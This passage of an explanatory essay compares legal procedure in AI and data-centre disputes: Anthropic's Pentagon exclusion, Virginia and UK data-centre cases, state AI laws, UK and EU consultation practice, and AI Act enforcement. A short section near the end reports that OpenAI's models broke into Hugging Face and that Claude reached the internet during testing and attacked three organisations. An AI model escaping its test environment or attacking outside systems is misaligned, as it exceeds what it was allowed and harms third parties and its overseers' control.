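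For now the Section 4713 exclusion stands, so Anthropic remains outside the Pentagon's supply chain despite its victory in California. Lin's judgment there still matters for the rest of its business because it covers the president's order to other agencies and the ban on dealing with military contractors. The government's appeal against the March injunction had been on hold at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

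If the D.C. Circuit's ruling survives, the head of an agency outside the Pentagon could also cite an urgent national security interest, exclude an AI supplier under Section 4713, and hear the company's response later. The supplier could challenge that decision only in the D.C. Circuit.

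## State AI rules and data-centre approvals in court

Anthropic complained that the Pentagon acted before hearing from it. Officials in Prince William County, Virginia, did hear from the public, for more than 17 hours, before approving a huge group of data centres, which house the computers AI runs on. Courts still cancelled the approval because the county had not advertised the meeting properly.

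### An unconfirmed advertisement

The Digital Gateway would have put up to 37 data centres on about 1,760 acres of mostly rural land near the Manassas battlefield. Its developers, QTS and Compass, planned roughly 22 million square feet of floor space. All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026) cites an opponent's estimate that the site would have needed 3 to 6 gigawatts of power. QTS expected the project to bring tens of billions of dollars of investment, according to Reuters' *Blackstone’s QTS terminates Digital Gateway data center project in Virginia* (2026).

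The county had zoned the land for farming, so its Board of Supervisors had to pass three rezoning ordinances. Judge Raphael (2026), in *Board of County Supervisors of Prince William County, Virginia v. Oak Valley*, explained what notice the board owed the public. State law and the county's own ordinance together required:

- two newspaper advertisements, at least six days apart
- the first of them no more than 14 days before the vote
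- a statement of where people could read the proposed text
- a hearing at least five days after the second advertisement

Virginia had dropped the last requirement from state law in 2023, but the county's ordinance still included it, so the court required the county to follow it.

The county planned to advertise in *The Washington Post* on 28 November and 5 December 2023 and hold the hearing on 12 December, which would have met every requirement. The board's clerk sent the advertisement to the newspaper on 20 November. The newspaper quoted $7,509.48 and asked her to confirm by 3 p.m. the next day. She didn't, so the first advertisement never ran. The county kept the hearing date and bought three replacements, each with a fault.

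| Advertisement | What was wrong with it |
|---|---|
| 2 December | The proposed ordinances were not available to read until 7 December |
| 5 December | The same, and it ran only three days after the first |
| 9 December | It ran only three days before the hearing |

One woman took the first advertisement to the clerk's office on 4 December and asked to see the documents. Staff told her the documents would not be available until 7 December. The county argued that it only had to tell people where the text would eventually be available. The court replied that this reading would let a board withhold the text until the day before the meeting.

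The supervisors knew about the notice problem before they voted. A lawyer for some of the landowners had written the day before to demand proper notice, and Supervisor Robert Weir moved to postpone the hearing until the county had given it. The motion failed by five votes to three. The board then heard the developers, its own staff and the public in a meeting that lasted 27 hours. Overnight, while people were still speaking, the developers submitted revised versions of their binding promises, which staff said they could not check thoroughly. The board approved the rezonings by four votes to three, with one abstention, against the recommendations of its staff and its planning commission.

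### Why attending the hearing did not cure the notice

Two groups of neighbours sued within the 30 days that Virginia allows, and two trial judges disagreed. Judge Tracy Hudson dismissed one case in October 2024, relying on a provision that protects a county if it submits a correct advertisement on time and the newspaper fails to run it. Judge Kimberly Irving held a five-day trial in the other case, found that the county, not the newspaper, was at fault, and voided all three rezonings in August 2025. On 31 March 2026 the Virginia Court of Appeals unanimously upheld her result.

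The county's best argument was that the missing notice had not harmed the plaintiffs. Several knew about the meeting, and three had spoken at it. Virginia law bars people who knew of a hearing or took part in it from complaining about missing notice, but the court applied that bar only to the letters a county must send to nearby landowners. Advertisements protect everybody, including people who never hear about the meeting, so a neighbour with something at stake can enforce the advertising requirement even after attending.

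This reading determined the outcome for one of the three rezonings. Stephanie Chartrand, who lived 986 feet from the southern site, was the only plaintiff close enough to challenge its rezoning, and she had spoken at the hearing.

In Virginia, a zoning ordinance passed without proper notice is void from the start, even if the county missed a deadline by one day. A federal court reviewing an agency under the APA would have asked whether the error made any difference, but Virginia's courts don't ask that about zoning advertisements. Raphael acknowledged that this could disrupt months of planning, but answered that the legislature had chosen a stricter rule for zoning than for abandoning a minor road, which requires only "substantial" compliance.

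Under the strict rule, judges at least don't have to guess what would have happened with better notice. That would have been hard here because the board's chair, Ann Wheeler, cast the deciding vote and her term ended that month. One supervisor suggested at the meeting that colleagues were rushing so that Wheeler could take part.

In 2025 the same court had rejected a claim by most of the same neighbours that supervisors had a legal duty to "listen to and consider" what people told them before approving an earlier plan for the area. Many people would consider such a duty more important than the date of an advertisement. Yet a Virginia board that advertises late will lose even if it listens attentively, whereas ignoring what people say will not cost it the rezoning, at least in this kind of challenge. If Tyler is right that people judge officials partly by whether they seem to care, the law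 enforces the part of the process that contributes least to perceived legitimacy.

People who live near data centres are also unusually well placed to sue, because they can point to concrete harms. One neighbour feared for the well that supplied his family's water, another for his 25 beehives, and a third for two polo horses that are sensitive to noise. The court found that eight plaintiffs had shown a concrete threat of this kind. The safety group in *Public Citizen v. NHTSA* had no comparable injury. Careless procedure is therefore more likely to lead to a lawsuit over a data centre than over the AI models it runs.

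### A repair that needed two weeks and a willing board

The county could have fixed the notice before it voted. On the dates alone, it could have advertised on 14 and 21 December and held a hearing on 28 December, while Wheeler was still chair. The week between Christmas and New Year would have been inconvenient for a public meeting, but the hearing would apparently have been lawful. The developers later argued that the county's one-year limit for acting on applications prevented it from delaying the vote. The court rejected this partly because the developers had amended their applications, which restarted the year.

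After losing, the county could still advertise properly and vote again, and the 2022 plan that opened the area to data centres was still in force. But voters had by then removed supporters of the project from the board. Betsy Merritt, a lawyer at the National Trust for Historic Preservation, which supported the neighbours in court, told *Northern Virginia Magazine* that the new board would not have approved the project. The county and Compass gave up their appeals in April 2026. QTS continued alone until 2 July, when it withdrew its appeal and ended the project, according to Potomac Local News' *QTS Withdraws Supreme Court Appeal, Ending Proposed Digital Gateway Data Center Project* (2026). Five days later the supervisors unanimously rejected a different data-centre plan covering nearly 2,000 acres, according to WTOP News' *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data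 center plans* (2026).

Merritt thinks public opposition "ultimately" killed the Digital Gateway, which is true in a sense, but the opposition won its elections too late to stop the 2023 vote. The notice defect gave the new board majority a decision it would not otherwise have had. Without the faulty advertisements, the board would have inherited three valid rezonings, and undoing those is probably much harder than refusing to pass them.

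As in the survival example, a loss over procedure alone is fairly easy to repair if the officials still want the policy. A shortcut is therefore especially risky for a county in the last weeks of a board's term, because the lawsuit will continue after the current majority leaves, and the next board may not want to repair the mistake.

### Iver, where the government still wanted the building

The British case involved a more careful hearing and a much smaller building. Greystoke, a developer, applied to build a 90-megawatt data centre of up to 72,000 square metres on a former landfill site at Iver, west of London. The land is in the green belt, where planning policy restricts building. Buckinghamshire Council refused permission, and central government took over the appeal. An inspector held a public inquiry in December 2024 and recommended approval.

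The Ministry of Housing, Communities & Local Government (2025) granted permission on 9 July. In its decision letter, it explained how the scheme differed from a larger one that ministers had rejected on the same site in 2023. The ministry weighed the harm to the landscape against jobs, the shortage of other sites, and an estimate that the area around Slough needed about 2,486 megawatts of extra capacity between 2024 and 2029. It also gave reasons for departing from the inspector's view on the green belt. The letter appears to fit much of Mashaw's case for requiring officials to give reasons.

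The permission's weak point was one sentence in which the ministry agreed with the inspector that the project did not need an environmental impact assessment. British law requires this formal study for developments likely to have significant environmental effects. Foxglove, a non-profit that campaigns on technology, and Global Action Plan, an environmental charity, challenged the permission in August 2025.

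On 19 January 2026 the government admitted a "serious logical error" and agreed that a court should cancel the permission, according to *Government admits to “serious error” as permission granted for legal case* (2026) by Leigh Day, the claimants' solicitors. It accepted that it had been wrong to approve the scheme without commitments from the developer to limit the environmental impact, and wrong to decide that no assessment was necessary. Parke (2026) reported in *Government concedes it wrongly granted planning permission for Iver data centre* that the claimants' barrister told the High Court that the concession concerned the effect of the centre's electricity supply on the climate. The error appears to have been that officials judged the effects too small to need study because of measures that nobody had obliged the developer to take.

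Greystoke continued to contest the claim, and on 22 January the High Court let all of it proceed. In April the developer accepted that its environmental measures had to be made binding through a contract with the council. Global Action Plan's *Landmark data centre case sets precedent for binding environmental protections* (2026) presents this as a precedent. The concession may well influence other developers, but they can refuse to do the same, and it doesn't bind a court as a judgment would.

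The law firm Gowling WLG called the government's retreat "a procedural capitulation, not a policy U‑turn". That seems right, because the concession did not affect the ministry's reasons for wanting the building, and the government still wanted it. The co-chair of the Iver residents' association said, "We are being sold out." The residents had objected to having a data centre next door at all, and they gained enforceable promises about its energy.

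A missing step had very different results in the two places. In Virginia it ended a project nearly 30 times as large as the one at Iver, although the fault had nothing to do with noise, power or the battlefield. At Iver the fault concerned the issues people were worried about, and the remedy was a better set of commitments. The seriousness of the fault explains very little of this difference. Under Virginia law the fault was enough to end the project, and the county's new board did not want to repair it, while the ministry and the developer at Iver both had good reason to repair theirs.

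Better procedure would have prevented both lawsuits from succeeding on the grounds they did. The county needed to answer an email, and the ministry needed an assessment or binding conditions that would justify doing without one. Neither step would have satisfied the neighbours, but courts usually don't cancel an approval just because neighbours are unhappy with it.

### California's long rulemaking

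California's privacy regulator took far more care over its rules on automated decisions, such as those made with software that helps companies choose whom to hire. A 2020 ballot measure created the California Privacy Protection Agency and required it to regulate people's rights to opt out of such decisions and to learn about them. The agency first asked for views in 2021 and did so again in 2023. It published a formal proposal in November 2024, took comments until February 2025, then revised the text and took comments on the new version until June. Its board adopted the rules that July, almost four years after the first request for views. A separate state office that reviews regulations for procedure and legal authority approved them in September. The rules took effect in January 2026, but businesses have another year to comply with the duties on automated decisions.

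The agency narrowed the rules considerably after receiving hundreds of comments. The 2024 proposal covered software that substantially helped a person to decide, but the final rules cover only technology that replaces or nearly replaces human decision-making. The agency also dropped proposed rights to opt out of behavioural advertising and of the use of personal data to train automated systems.

This response is much larger than Love's figures on federal rules would suggest. But business groups had asked for most of these changes, and Governor Gavin Newsom had also urged the agency to narrow its plans, so it is hard to say how much the comments achieved by themselves. The largest changes also removed some protections for the public, which counts against the hope that comments will add them.

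Those four years gave the agency a strong defence against any claim that a company had no warning or no chance to object. A company would do better to argue that the ballot measure did not authorise some part of the rules, which the agency could not rebut by pointing to the many comments it received.

Long consultation carries a legal risk because opponents can use the delay against the agency in court. The ballot measure had set a deadline of July 2022 for the agency's first privacy rules, but the agency finished them in March 2023. The California Chamber of Commerce sued, arguing that businesses should get a full year to prepare, as the original timetable implied. A trial court agreed and postponed enforcement, but an appeals court reversed that decision in early 2024.

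### What xAI argued against Colorado

Colorado passed its AI Act in May 2024. The Act covered "high-risk" systems that played a substantial part in decisions such as those about jobs, loans, housing and health care. Companies that built or used these systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", and to publish or hand over information about the risks. The legislature later postponed the main duties to 30 June 2026. In April 2026, xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued to block the Act, and the Justice Department joined the case. The December 2025 order on state AI laws had told the department to bring suits of this kind.

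The challenge rested on four constitutional claims.

The First Amendment limits a state's power to control what people and companies express, or to make them voice the state's opinions. A developer can argue that a duty to prevent discriminatory outputs forces it to build the state's views into its model. This argument is stronger when the duty covers a chatbot's answers on contested subjects than when it covers a score in a loan application, which looks more like conduct. States have more freedom to require businesses to disclose plain facts than to make them express opinions.

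**Commerce.** The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts have inferred that a state may not discriminate against outside businesses or burden that trade excessively. A developer normally trains one model for the whole country, so a duty imposed by Colorado may change the model people use in Texas. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms were in other states. The commerce claim is probably the hardest of the four to win.

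A law can't be so vague that people don't know what it requires of them. Courts have long applied the standard of "reasonable care" to drivers and doctors, but it is less clear how it applies to a general-purpose model whose maker can't foresee every use.

The Act's definition of algorithmic discrimination excluded using a system to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Opponents can argue on equal protection grounds that the state forbade some unequal treatment based on characteristics such as race while approving other treatment of the same kind. Supporters can reply that reaching more applicants takes nothing away from anyone.

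None of these claims depends on how Colorado made the law. Under *Bi-Metallic*, the legislature had no duty to take comments. If the First Amendment forbids a state to require something of a speaker, the requirement would be unconstitutional even if the legislature had published a draft, waited a year and answered 10,000 letters.

A comment period could have helped a little against the vagueness claim, because companies would have pointed out the phrases they didn't understand. The Act also let the state's attorney general write rules, which could have defined those phrases. But consultation would answer the claim only if it led to clearer wording, which lawmakers could also write without consulting anyone.

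### Defects of process and defects of power

One way to sort these disputes is by what the government could do after losing. Prince William County could place two advertisements and vote again on the same ordinances. The British government could order an assessment, or secure the promises it had relied on, and grant the same permission. Both cases involve procedural defects, which a government can cure by completing the step it missed.

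If Colorado lost on free-speech grounds, it would lack the power to pass the same Act again, even if it repeated a procedural step. It would have to write a different law that requires less of developers. If California's agency exceeded the ballot measure, it would have acted beyond its power, and would have to get more authority from voters or legislators or drop part of its rules.

The labels courts use can hide this difference. In Virginia, a county has no power to rezone without giving notice, so the ordinances were void from the start, just as they would be if the county had never had any authority over the land. But to cure the defect, the county only had to advertise twice and hold a vote. Some cases involve both kinds of defect, as Judge Lin found in the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic.

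Davis Noll's count suggests that defects of power are the more common problem, at least for federal agencies, and AI laws seem especially exposed to them because they often regulate what a system may say. A state can still use procedure to find such defects early. A developer that intends to sue over speech has good reason to say so in its comments, and a legislature that reads them can narrow its bill before a judge has to. Finding the problem this way costs much less than litigation, but it helps only if lawmakers are prepared to change the text.

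## Consultation and the right to be heard in the EU and the UK

In March 2026 the British government abandoned its preferred plan for AI and copyright without a court ordering it to. Most respondents to its consultation had opposed the plan. Neither the UK nor the European Union has an equivalent of the Administrative Procedure Act. British judges have developed rules on fair consultation case by case, while the European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU laws, mostly sets its own consultation rules.

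### The Gunning principles

British public bodies have no general duty to consult. According to *Public consultation UK*, a guide by the law firm Pinsent Masons, a duty can come from a statute, or from a promise or established practice that gives people a "legitimate expectation" of being consulted. Courts may also require consultation where failing to consult would be conspicuously unfair.

A body that does consult must do so fairly. In 1985 Stephen Sedley, a barrister, proposed four rules in a case against the London borough of Brent, and the judge accepted them. They are called the Gunning principles, after the case, and The Consultation Institute's *Implications of the Gunning Principles* sets them out:

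1. The body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage.
2. It must give enough reasons for people to consider the proposals and respond intelligently.
3. It must allow adequate time for this.
4. It must conscientiously take the responses into account.

The UK Supreme Court first endorsed the principles in 2014, as Pinsent Masons' *Supreme Court endorses basic requirements of a “fair” consultation exercise* reported. Lower courts had already applied them for decades. The Consultation Institute's *Public Participation in Practice* mentions a district council that broke the third by giving a parish council too little time to comment on a massive warehouse. A government department broke the fourth by announcing a decision on water rates so soon after the consultation that it seemed not to have considered the responses.

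The fourth principle is looser than the American rule, because a British body must consider the responses but generally need not answer each significant point in writing. Ministers may still favour one option when they consult, although the first principle looks stricter than the American rule. Judges treat predisposition as lawful but predetermination as unlawful. The barristers' chambers 11KBW describes a 2024 High Court case about a police commissioner that was decided partly on this distinction.

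### A nuclear consultation that had to be repeated

In 2003 the UK government promised "the fullest public consultation" before it changed its policy of not supporting new nuclear power stations. It reviewed the policy, took submissions, and in July 2006 backed the building of new stations. Greenpeace sued. As Thornton and Edwards explain in *Power hungry*, Greenpeace argued that the promise had created a legitimate expectation, and that the consultation was inadequate and did not satisfy it.

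Mr Justice Sullivan agreed in February 2007. Important information about the cost of new stations and the disposal of their waste had become available only after the consultation closed, according to World Nuclear News' *Consultation ruled 'seriously flawed'*, so people could not respond intelligently. In *Greenpeace Ltd, Regina (on the Application of) v Secretary of State*, Sullivan applied the test of whether something had gone clearly and radically wrong, and found that it had. He wrote that hindsight would almost always suggest improvements, and that this was "most emphatically not the test".

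Monckton Chambers' *Greenpeace Wins its High Court Bid* (2007) describes the remedy as a declaration, which is a court's statement that the government acted unlawfully and does not cancel the decision. Some press reports instead described it as an order quashing the decision.

The trade and industry secretary, Alistair Darling, accepted the ruling rather than appeal and promised to consult again, while warning of a "race against time" with climate change. The second consultation ran from May to October 2007, and in January 2008 the government again decided in favour of new nuclear power stations. The case had delayed the policy by about 18 months, counting from the first decision. Respondents had better information the second time, but the government still adopted the policy Greenpeace opposed, and later governments led by another party kept it. As with the data centre at Iver, ministers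 still wanted the result and had time to correct the process.

### Copyright and AI

The consultation on copyright opened on 17 December 2024 and ran for ten weeks. AI developers train their models on enormous numbers of books, songs and pictures, often without asking the people who made them. The government offered four options:

- leave the law as it was
- require developers to get a licence in all cases
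- create a broad exception that lets developers copy works for training without permission
- create the same exception, but let copyright owners opt out

When the UK government consulted on copyright and AI, it presented one option as its preference, as its *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment* confirms. Under that option, developers could have assumed that they had consent unless an owner objected. Well-known figures in the creative industries campaigned against any use of their work without explicit consent, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026). Critics also objected that the government had already chosen the outcome.

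That argument would probably have failed in court, because a stated preference is only evidence of predisposition. An American agency has to go further and publish the rule it intends to adopt. Consulting on a specific proposal saves people from guessing what they are supposed to criticise, but it also makes them suspect that nobody will listen.

A court also could not have done much about it, because the government would have needed an Act of Parliament to change copyright law, and British judges don't strike down Acts over a poor consultation. So the dispute moved to Parliament, where the two Houses disagreed about AI and copyright while passing a data bill in 2025. They compromised by requiring the government to publish an economic assessment of the four options and a wider report by 18 March 2026.

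The consultation received 11,520 responses, according to Wilkins's *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament* (2026). Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal* (2026) reports that 88 per cent favoured requiring licences in all cases. The figure doesn't measure public opinion, because respondents were self-selected and the creative industries had campaigned hard. But it was awkward for a government that wanted the opposite, and ministers had already acknowledged that stating a preference was a mistake.

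The government dropped its earlier preference in its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on the day of its deadline. According to a summary by the law firm Birketts, *Copyright and artificial intelligence UK government report March 2026* (2026), the government would not proceed with any of the four options for the time being. It kept them all open and planned to gather more evidence. The economic assessment put no monetary value on the costs or benefits of any option.

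In practice, the law stayed as it was, which had been the consultation's first option. The respondents stopped a change they disliked but didn't get the licensing rule most of them wanted. Fifteen months after the consultation opened, neither novelists nor AI developers knew what the eventual rule would be.

### Rules the Commission made for itself

In the EU, normally only the Commission can propose a law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then amend and pass it. The EU treaties require the Commission to consult widely. Under its own Better Regulation rules, before making an important proposal the Commission should normally also hold a public consultation and prepare an impact assessment, which compares the likely effects of several options.

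The Commission argues that the Better Regulation rules are policy-making tools, not binding law. A campaign group that thinks the Commission has broken them will struggle to get the EU's Court of Justice to hear the complaint. A proposal is not a final decision, and a private challenger to a finished law generally has to show that it affects them directly and individually. Member states can sue more easily, but in *Czech Republic v Parliament and Council* (2019) the Court upheld stricter gun rules even though the Commission had not prepared an impact assessment, because the agreement between the EU institutions on better law-making doesn't require one in every case.

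People therefore complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration and can recommend changes but can't cancel a law. In November 2025 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared "urgent" proposals on corporate sustainability, migrant smuggling and farming. According to her *Recommendation on the European Commission’s compliance with ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2025), the Commission published its evidence for the farming proposal more than nine months after making the proposal, which had by then been law for seven months. On corporate sustainability, the Commission gave its own departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment.

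Anjinho accepted that the Commission needs some freedom to decide what is urgent, but its reasons for urgency had ranged from farmers' protests to its leaders' changing priorities. On that approach, anything could be urgent if the leadership said so. She asked for a definition of urgency, and in April 2026 the Commission offered a list of factors that included a "political context creating a need for urgent action".

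In the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026), Anjinho called this too vague, closed the three cases and promised to monitor what the Commission did next. Campaigners have since complained about another package, on food and animal feed. According to The Good Lobby's *The Food & Feed Omnibus proposal challenged before the EU Ombudsman*, the Commission received more than 6,440 comments before proposing the package but again prepared no impact assessment.

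A US court reviewing a claim of good cause would have asked for a documented threat, and could have set the rule aside if it found none. Anjinho criticised the Commission's reasoning on much the same grounds, but she could get no more than a promise that it would do better.

### Amending the AI Act without an impact assessment

Six days before Anjinho made her recommendation, the Commission proposed amending the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission wanted to postpone them until technical standards were ready, but no later than December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. It also wanted to stop requiring companies to make sure their staff understand AI and to register certain systems they had themselves judged not to be high-risk.

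The Commission did not prepare a separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments "technical in nature". Niestadt (2026) notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a European Parliament research service briefing, that not everybody agreed and that the consultations were "quite brief". The call for evidence lasted four weeks.

The Commission's description is hard to accept. It estimated that the amendments would save businesses and public authorities up to €429.5 million a year, about half of it from changing the training duty. A change that large is a choice about who should bear which costs. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* (2026) makes a similar criticism. *AI Omnibus*, by the civil society law group ECNL, adds that the Commission mainly invited businesses to its "reality check" meetings. The Commission had not set up the advisory forum that the AI Act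 provided for such discussions.

The Commission's best defence for not carrying out a full assessment is that it might have taken too long. The standards weren't ready, and if the August deadline had passed without a postponement, companies would have had to comply with duties that nobody had fully explained. But that only justifies skipping the assessment for the postponement. The Commission could have proposed a short delay separately and taken more time over the changes to training and registration.

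Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed on a final text on 7 May 2026, and the amendments were part of the Act by 27 July, six days before the deadline. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* strongly criticises the result but acknowledges that lawmakers stopped one of the Commission's worst proposals. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, says in its own *The AI Omnibus* (2026) that the final text still undermines the EU's credibility.

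### A code with a thousand participants

The Commission took a much more open approach to its code of practice for general-purpose AI models, such as GPT and Claude, which can do many different tasks. The voluntary code helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act, and the Commission considers their commitments under it when setting a fine.

In September 2024 the Commission appointed 13 experts to lead the drafting. More than 1,000 participants took part in feedback workshops, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*. They included companies, academics and civil society groups. The drafting missed its original deadline, and the Commission published the finished code in July 2025.

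Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, reported that large technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting and used them to weaken the code. The US government also wrote to the Commission to oppose the code (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The campaign groups prepared a complaint to the Ombudsman alleging that consultancies hired to help with the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*).

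These complaints fit the American evidence that opening a process to everybody doesn't give everybody equal influence.

A later complaint concerned the code's content. The Act requires developers to keep information about the energy their models use. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, objected to the Commission that the code excuses them when the data are missing. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* (2026), the Commission answered that it could only judge whether the code as a whole was adequate. Lagodinsky complained to the Ombudsman in October 2025 (Bertuzzi, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*, 2025). The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in February 2026 and asked the Commission to explain why it couldn't assess individual parts.

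If the Commission is right, it can't correct one faulty clause without rejecting the work of a thousand people. An American agency would normally have to answer Lagodinsky's objection before issuing a binding rule, though perhaps not before issuing a voluntary code.

### What a company can say before the Commission acts

A company facing a penalty has much firmer rights than a person who wants to comment on a proposal. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Article 101* of the AI Act requires the Commission to send the company its preliminary findings and give it an opportunity to respond before imposing a fine. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

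The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The European Commission's *Article 93* says that officials "may" begin a structured dialogue with the provider first, so the provider can't insist on one. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows that the provider is still entitled to a hearing, because the Act applies the hearing rights in *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), a law on product safety checks.

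| Commission's action | What the provider gets first | Can the hearing come afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Preliminary findings, the documents they mention, and at least 21 days to reply in writing | No |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | At least 10 working days to respond | Yes, if the matter is too urgent |
| Interim measure before formal proceedings | Apparently the same 10 working days | Yes, and the Commission may use this power only in urgent cases |

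The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August after a consultation on the draft, sets out the details of the fining procedure. The company's reply may not exceed 50 pages, excluding annexes of evidence. The company can't see the Commission's file until it receives the preliminary findings, and officials may still black out other firms' secrets. A few outside lawyers and experts can normally see the full documents but may not show them to the company. The regulation doesn't provide for an oral hearing.

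Ten working days is two weeks, the time the company had for its written reply in the 90-day timetable sketched earlier. So EU law already treats a short hearing as practical, even when officials want a product off the market.

The right to be heard is weakest in urgent cases, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. In such cases, the Commission could keep a model off the market on a first impression that a company has broken the Act, and hear from the company later. It would have to hold that hearing as soon as possible and promptly review its decision. If the company disputed the urgency, the European courts would face much the same question that divided Judge Lin and the D.C. Circuit.

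### The inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

These rights may soon be tested for the first time. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was looking into both companies.

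Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January. As of 6 December, the Commission said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic therefore has preliminary findings to answer yet.

The companies' best argument may be that the AI Act doesn't cover the incidents, since it exempts research and both happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in October lawyers doubted the Act reaches that far. If it doesn't, the Commission will lose no matter how carefully it hears the companies. OpenAI's breach also happened before the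 Commission's power to fine took effect, which gives lawyers another ground for dispute.

### Durability and trust without the APA

The AI Act suggests that lawsuits over missing consultation are not the main threat to AI decisions. If they were, EU decisions should last longer than American ones, because EU courts rarely enforce the consultation rules. Yet lawmakers changed the Act before its high-risk rules began to apply, even though the Commission had prepared an impact assessment for the original law and lawmakers had spent about three years on it. The 2026 amendments lacked such an assessment but were fairly safe from a lawsuit over it. However, a later Commission could propose reversing them just as quickly. The AI Diffusion Rule was similarly easy to make and to abandon, in a part of American law where courts have almost no role.

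The comparison is a little unfair to the EU, because the amendments were legislation. Congress doesn't have to take comments or assess impacts before it passes a law, so on paper the EU requires more of its lawmakers than the United States does. Britain is also only partly an example of weak enforcement. Its courts will enforce a promise to consult, as they did for Greenpeace, but they can't strike down an Act of Parliament because such a promise was broken.

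It is even harder to tell whether weaker enforcement has made people trust AI decisions less. EDRi and ECNL distrusted the process behind the amendments, but they also disliked the amendments themselves, which industry groups generally welcomed. The code of practice drew complaints despite its thousand participants, and so did a ten-week British consultation that led the government to change its position. None of this measures what the wider public thinks. The evidence so far does not clearly show that weaker judicial enforcement has made AI decisions more durable or less trusted. Experiments in Belgium and Ireland come closer to testing the effect on trust.

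## What experiments show about procedure and perceived legitimacy

An experiment can separate people's opinions of a procedure from their opinions of the policy it produced. Researchers describe the same decision to everyone and vary only the account of how officials reached it. They assign the accounts at random, so if one group gives clearly higher ratings, the procedure it read about is the likely reason. Most of these experiments use short written scenarios, called vignettes, and collect the ratings a few minutes later.

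Some researchers measure whether people think a process was fair or an agency trustworthy, while others measure whether people accept the decision. Good procedure fairly reliably improves people's view of the process, but whether it also makes them accept a decision they dislike is much less certain.

### Nine ways to decide when pilots retire

American airline pilots must retire at 65. Feinstein and Walters told about 4,000 people that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was considering raising the age to 75, which would ease a shortage of pilots but might put passengers at risk. Each person then read one of nine accounts of how the agency would decide. In the control version, the FAA simply wrote the policy and published it. Participants answered eight questions about the agency, including how accountable, fair, legitimate and trustworthy it was, and the researchers averaged the answers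 into one score from 1 to 7.

| How the FAA decided | Average score |
|---|---|
| Alone (control) | 4.42 |
| Plain notice and comment | 4.57 |
| An FAA "public advocate" commented on the public's behalf | 4.75 |
| A mini-public of ordinary people discussed the options and voted | 4.76 |
| Public advocate, plus notice and comment | 4.78 |
| Mini-public, plus notice and comment | 4.82 |
| Airline executives, union leaders, safety advocates and passengers deliberated | 4.88 |
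| Balanced comment, in which the FAA sought out groups that might not have responded | 4.88 |
| Stakeholder deliberation, plus notice and comment | 5.05 |

Plain notice and comment, the procedure that most American law on rulemaking protects, produced the smallest gain of the eight alternatives, at 0.15 points. That gain could be due to chance (p = 0.07, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7 times in 100). The other gains were too large for chance to be a plausible explanation. The largest, 0.63 points, is about half a standard deviation, which is a large effect for a paragraph of text. Trump and Harris voters responded similarly.

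The wording may have put plain comment at a slight disadvantage. Participants who read about comment alone were told that the FAA invited comments, but not that it read any. Those who read about comment combined with something else were usually also told that the agency carefully considered the comments and answered the significant ones in writing, as the law requires.

The wording probably made stakeholder deliberation look better. If the executives, union leaders and others agreed, the FAA would adopt their proposal as its final decision or, in the combined version, publish it for comment. Participants were therefore approving something closer to a negotiated settlement than a consultation. It resembles the negotiated rulemaking that Coglianese studied, which people challenged in court about as often as ordinary rulemaking, so an agency could use the procedure the public likes best and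 still face the same litigation risk.

The average score also hides differences between questions. The mini-public by itself raised the legitimacy score by only 0.06 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Plain comment produced clear gains on just two of the eight questions. One asked how responsive the FAA was to "people like you", and the other asked how participants' opinion of an airline would change if it refused to follow the rule. Participants judged a disobedient airline more harshly when the public had been able to comment, but this measures how bystanders see disobedience, and an airline might see it differently.

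### Comments, experts and presidents

Ordinary public comment also had a weak effect in a larger set of experiments, even though participants read a more favourable description of it. Feinstein (2024) asked 9,078 people about one of three decisions: a ban by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau on most loans with interest above 36 per cent, a ten-hour limit on truckers' working days, and an Environmental Protection Agency decision to let power plants pollute more. Some participants read that the policy had been written by expert civil servants whom politicians could not fire for disagreeing. Others read that the agency had spent months considering comments and had answered them, or that the president had called for the policy and the White House had approved it.

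Participants might take a longer description as a sign of a more careful agency, whatever it describes. Feinstein therefore compared each version with a control of about the same length that contained only bland facts about how regulations work. These are the differences in perceived legitimacy, again on a seven-point scale:

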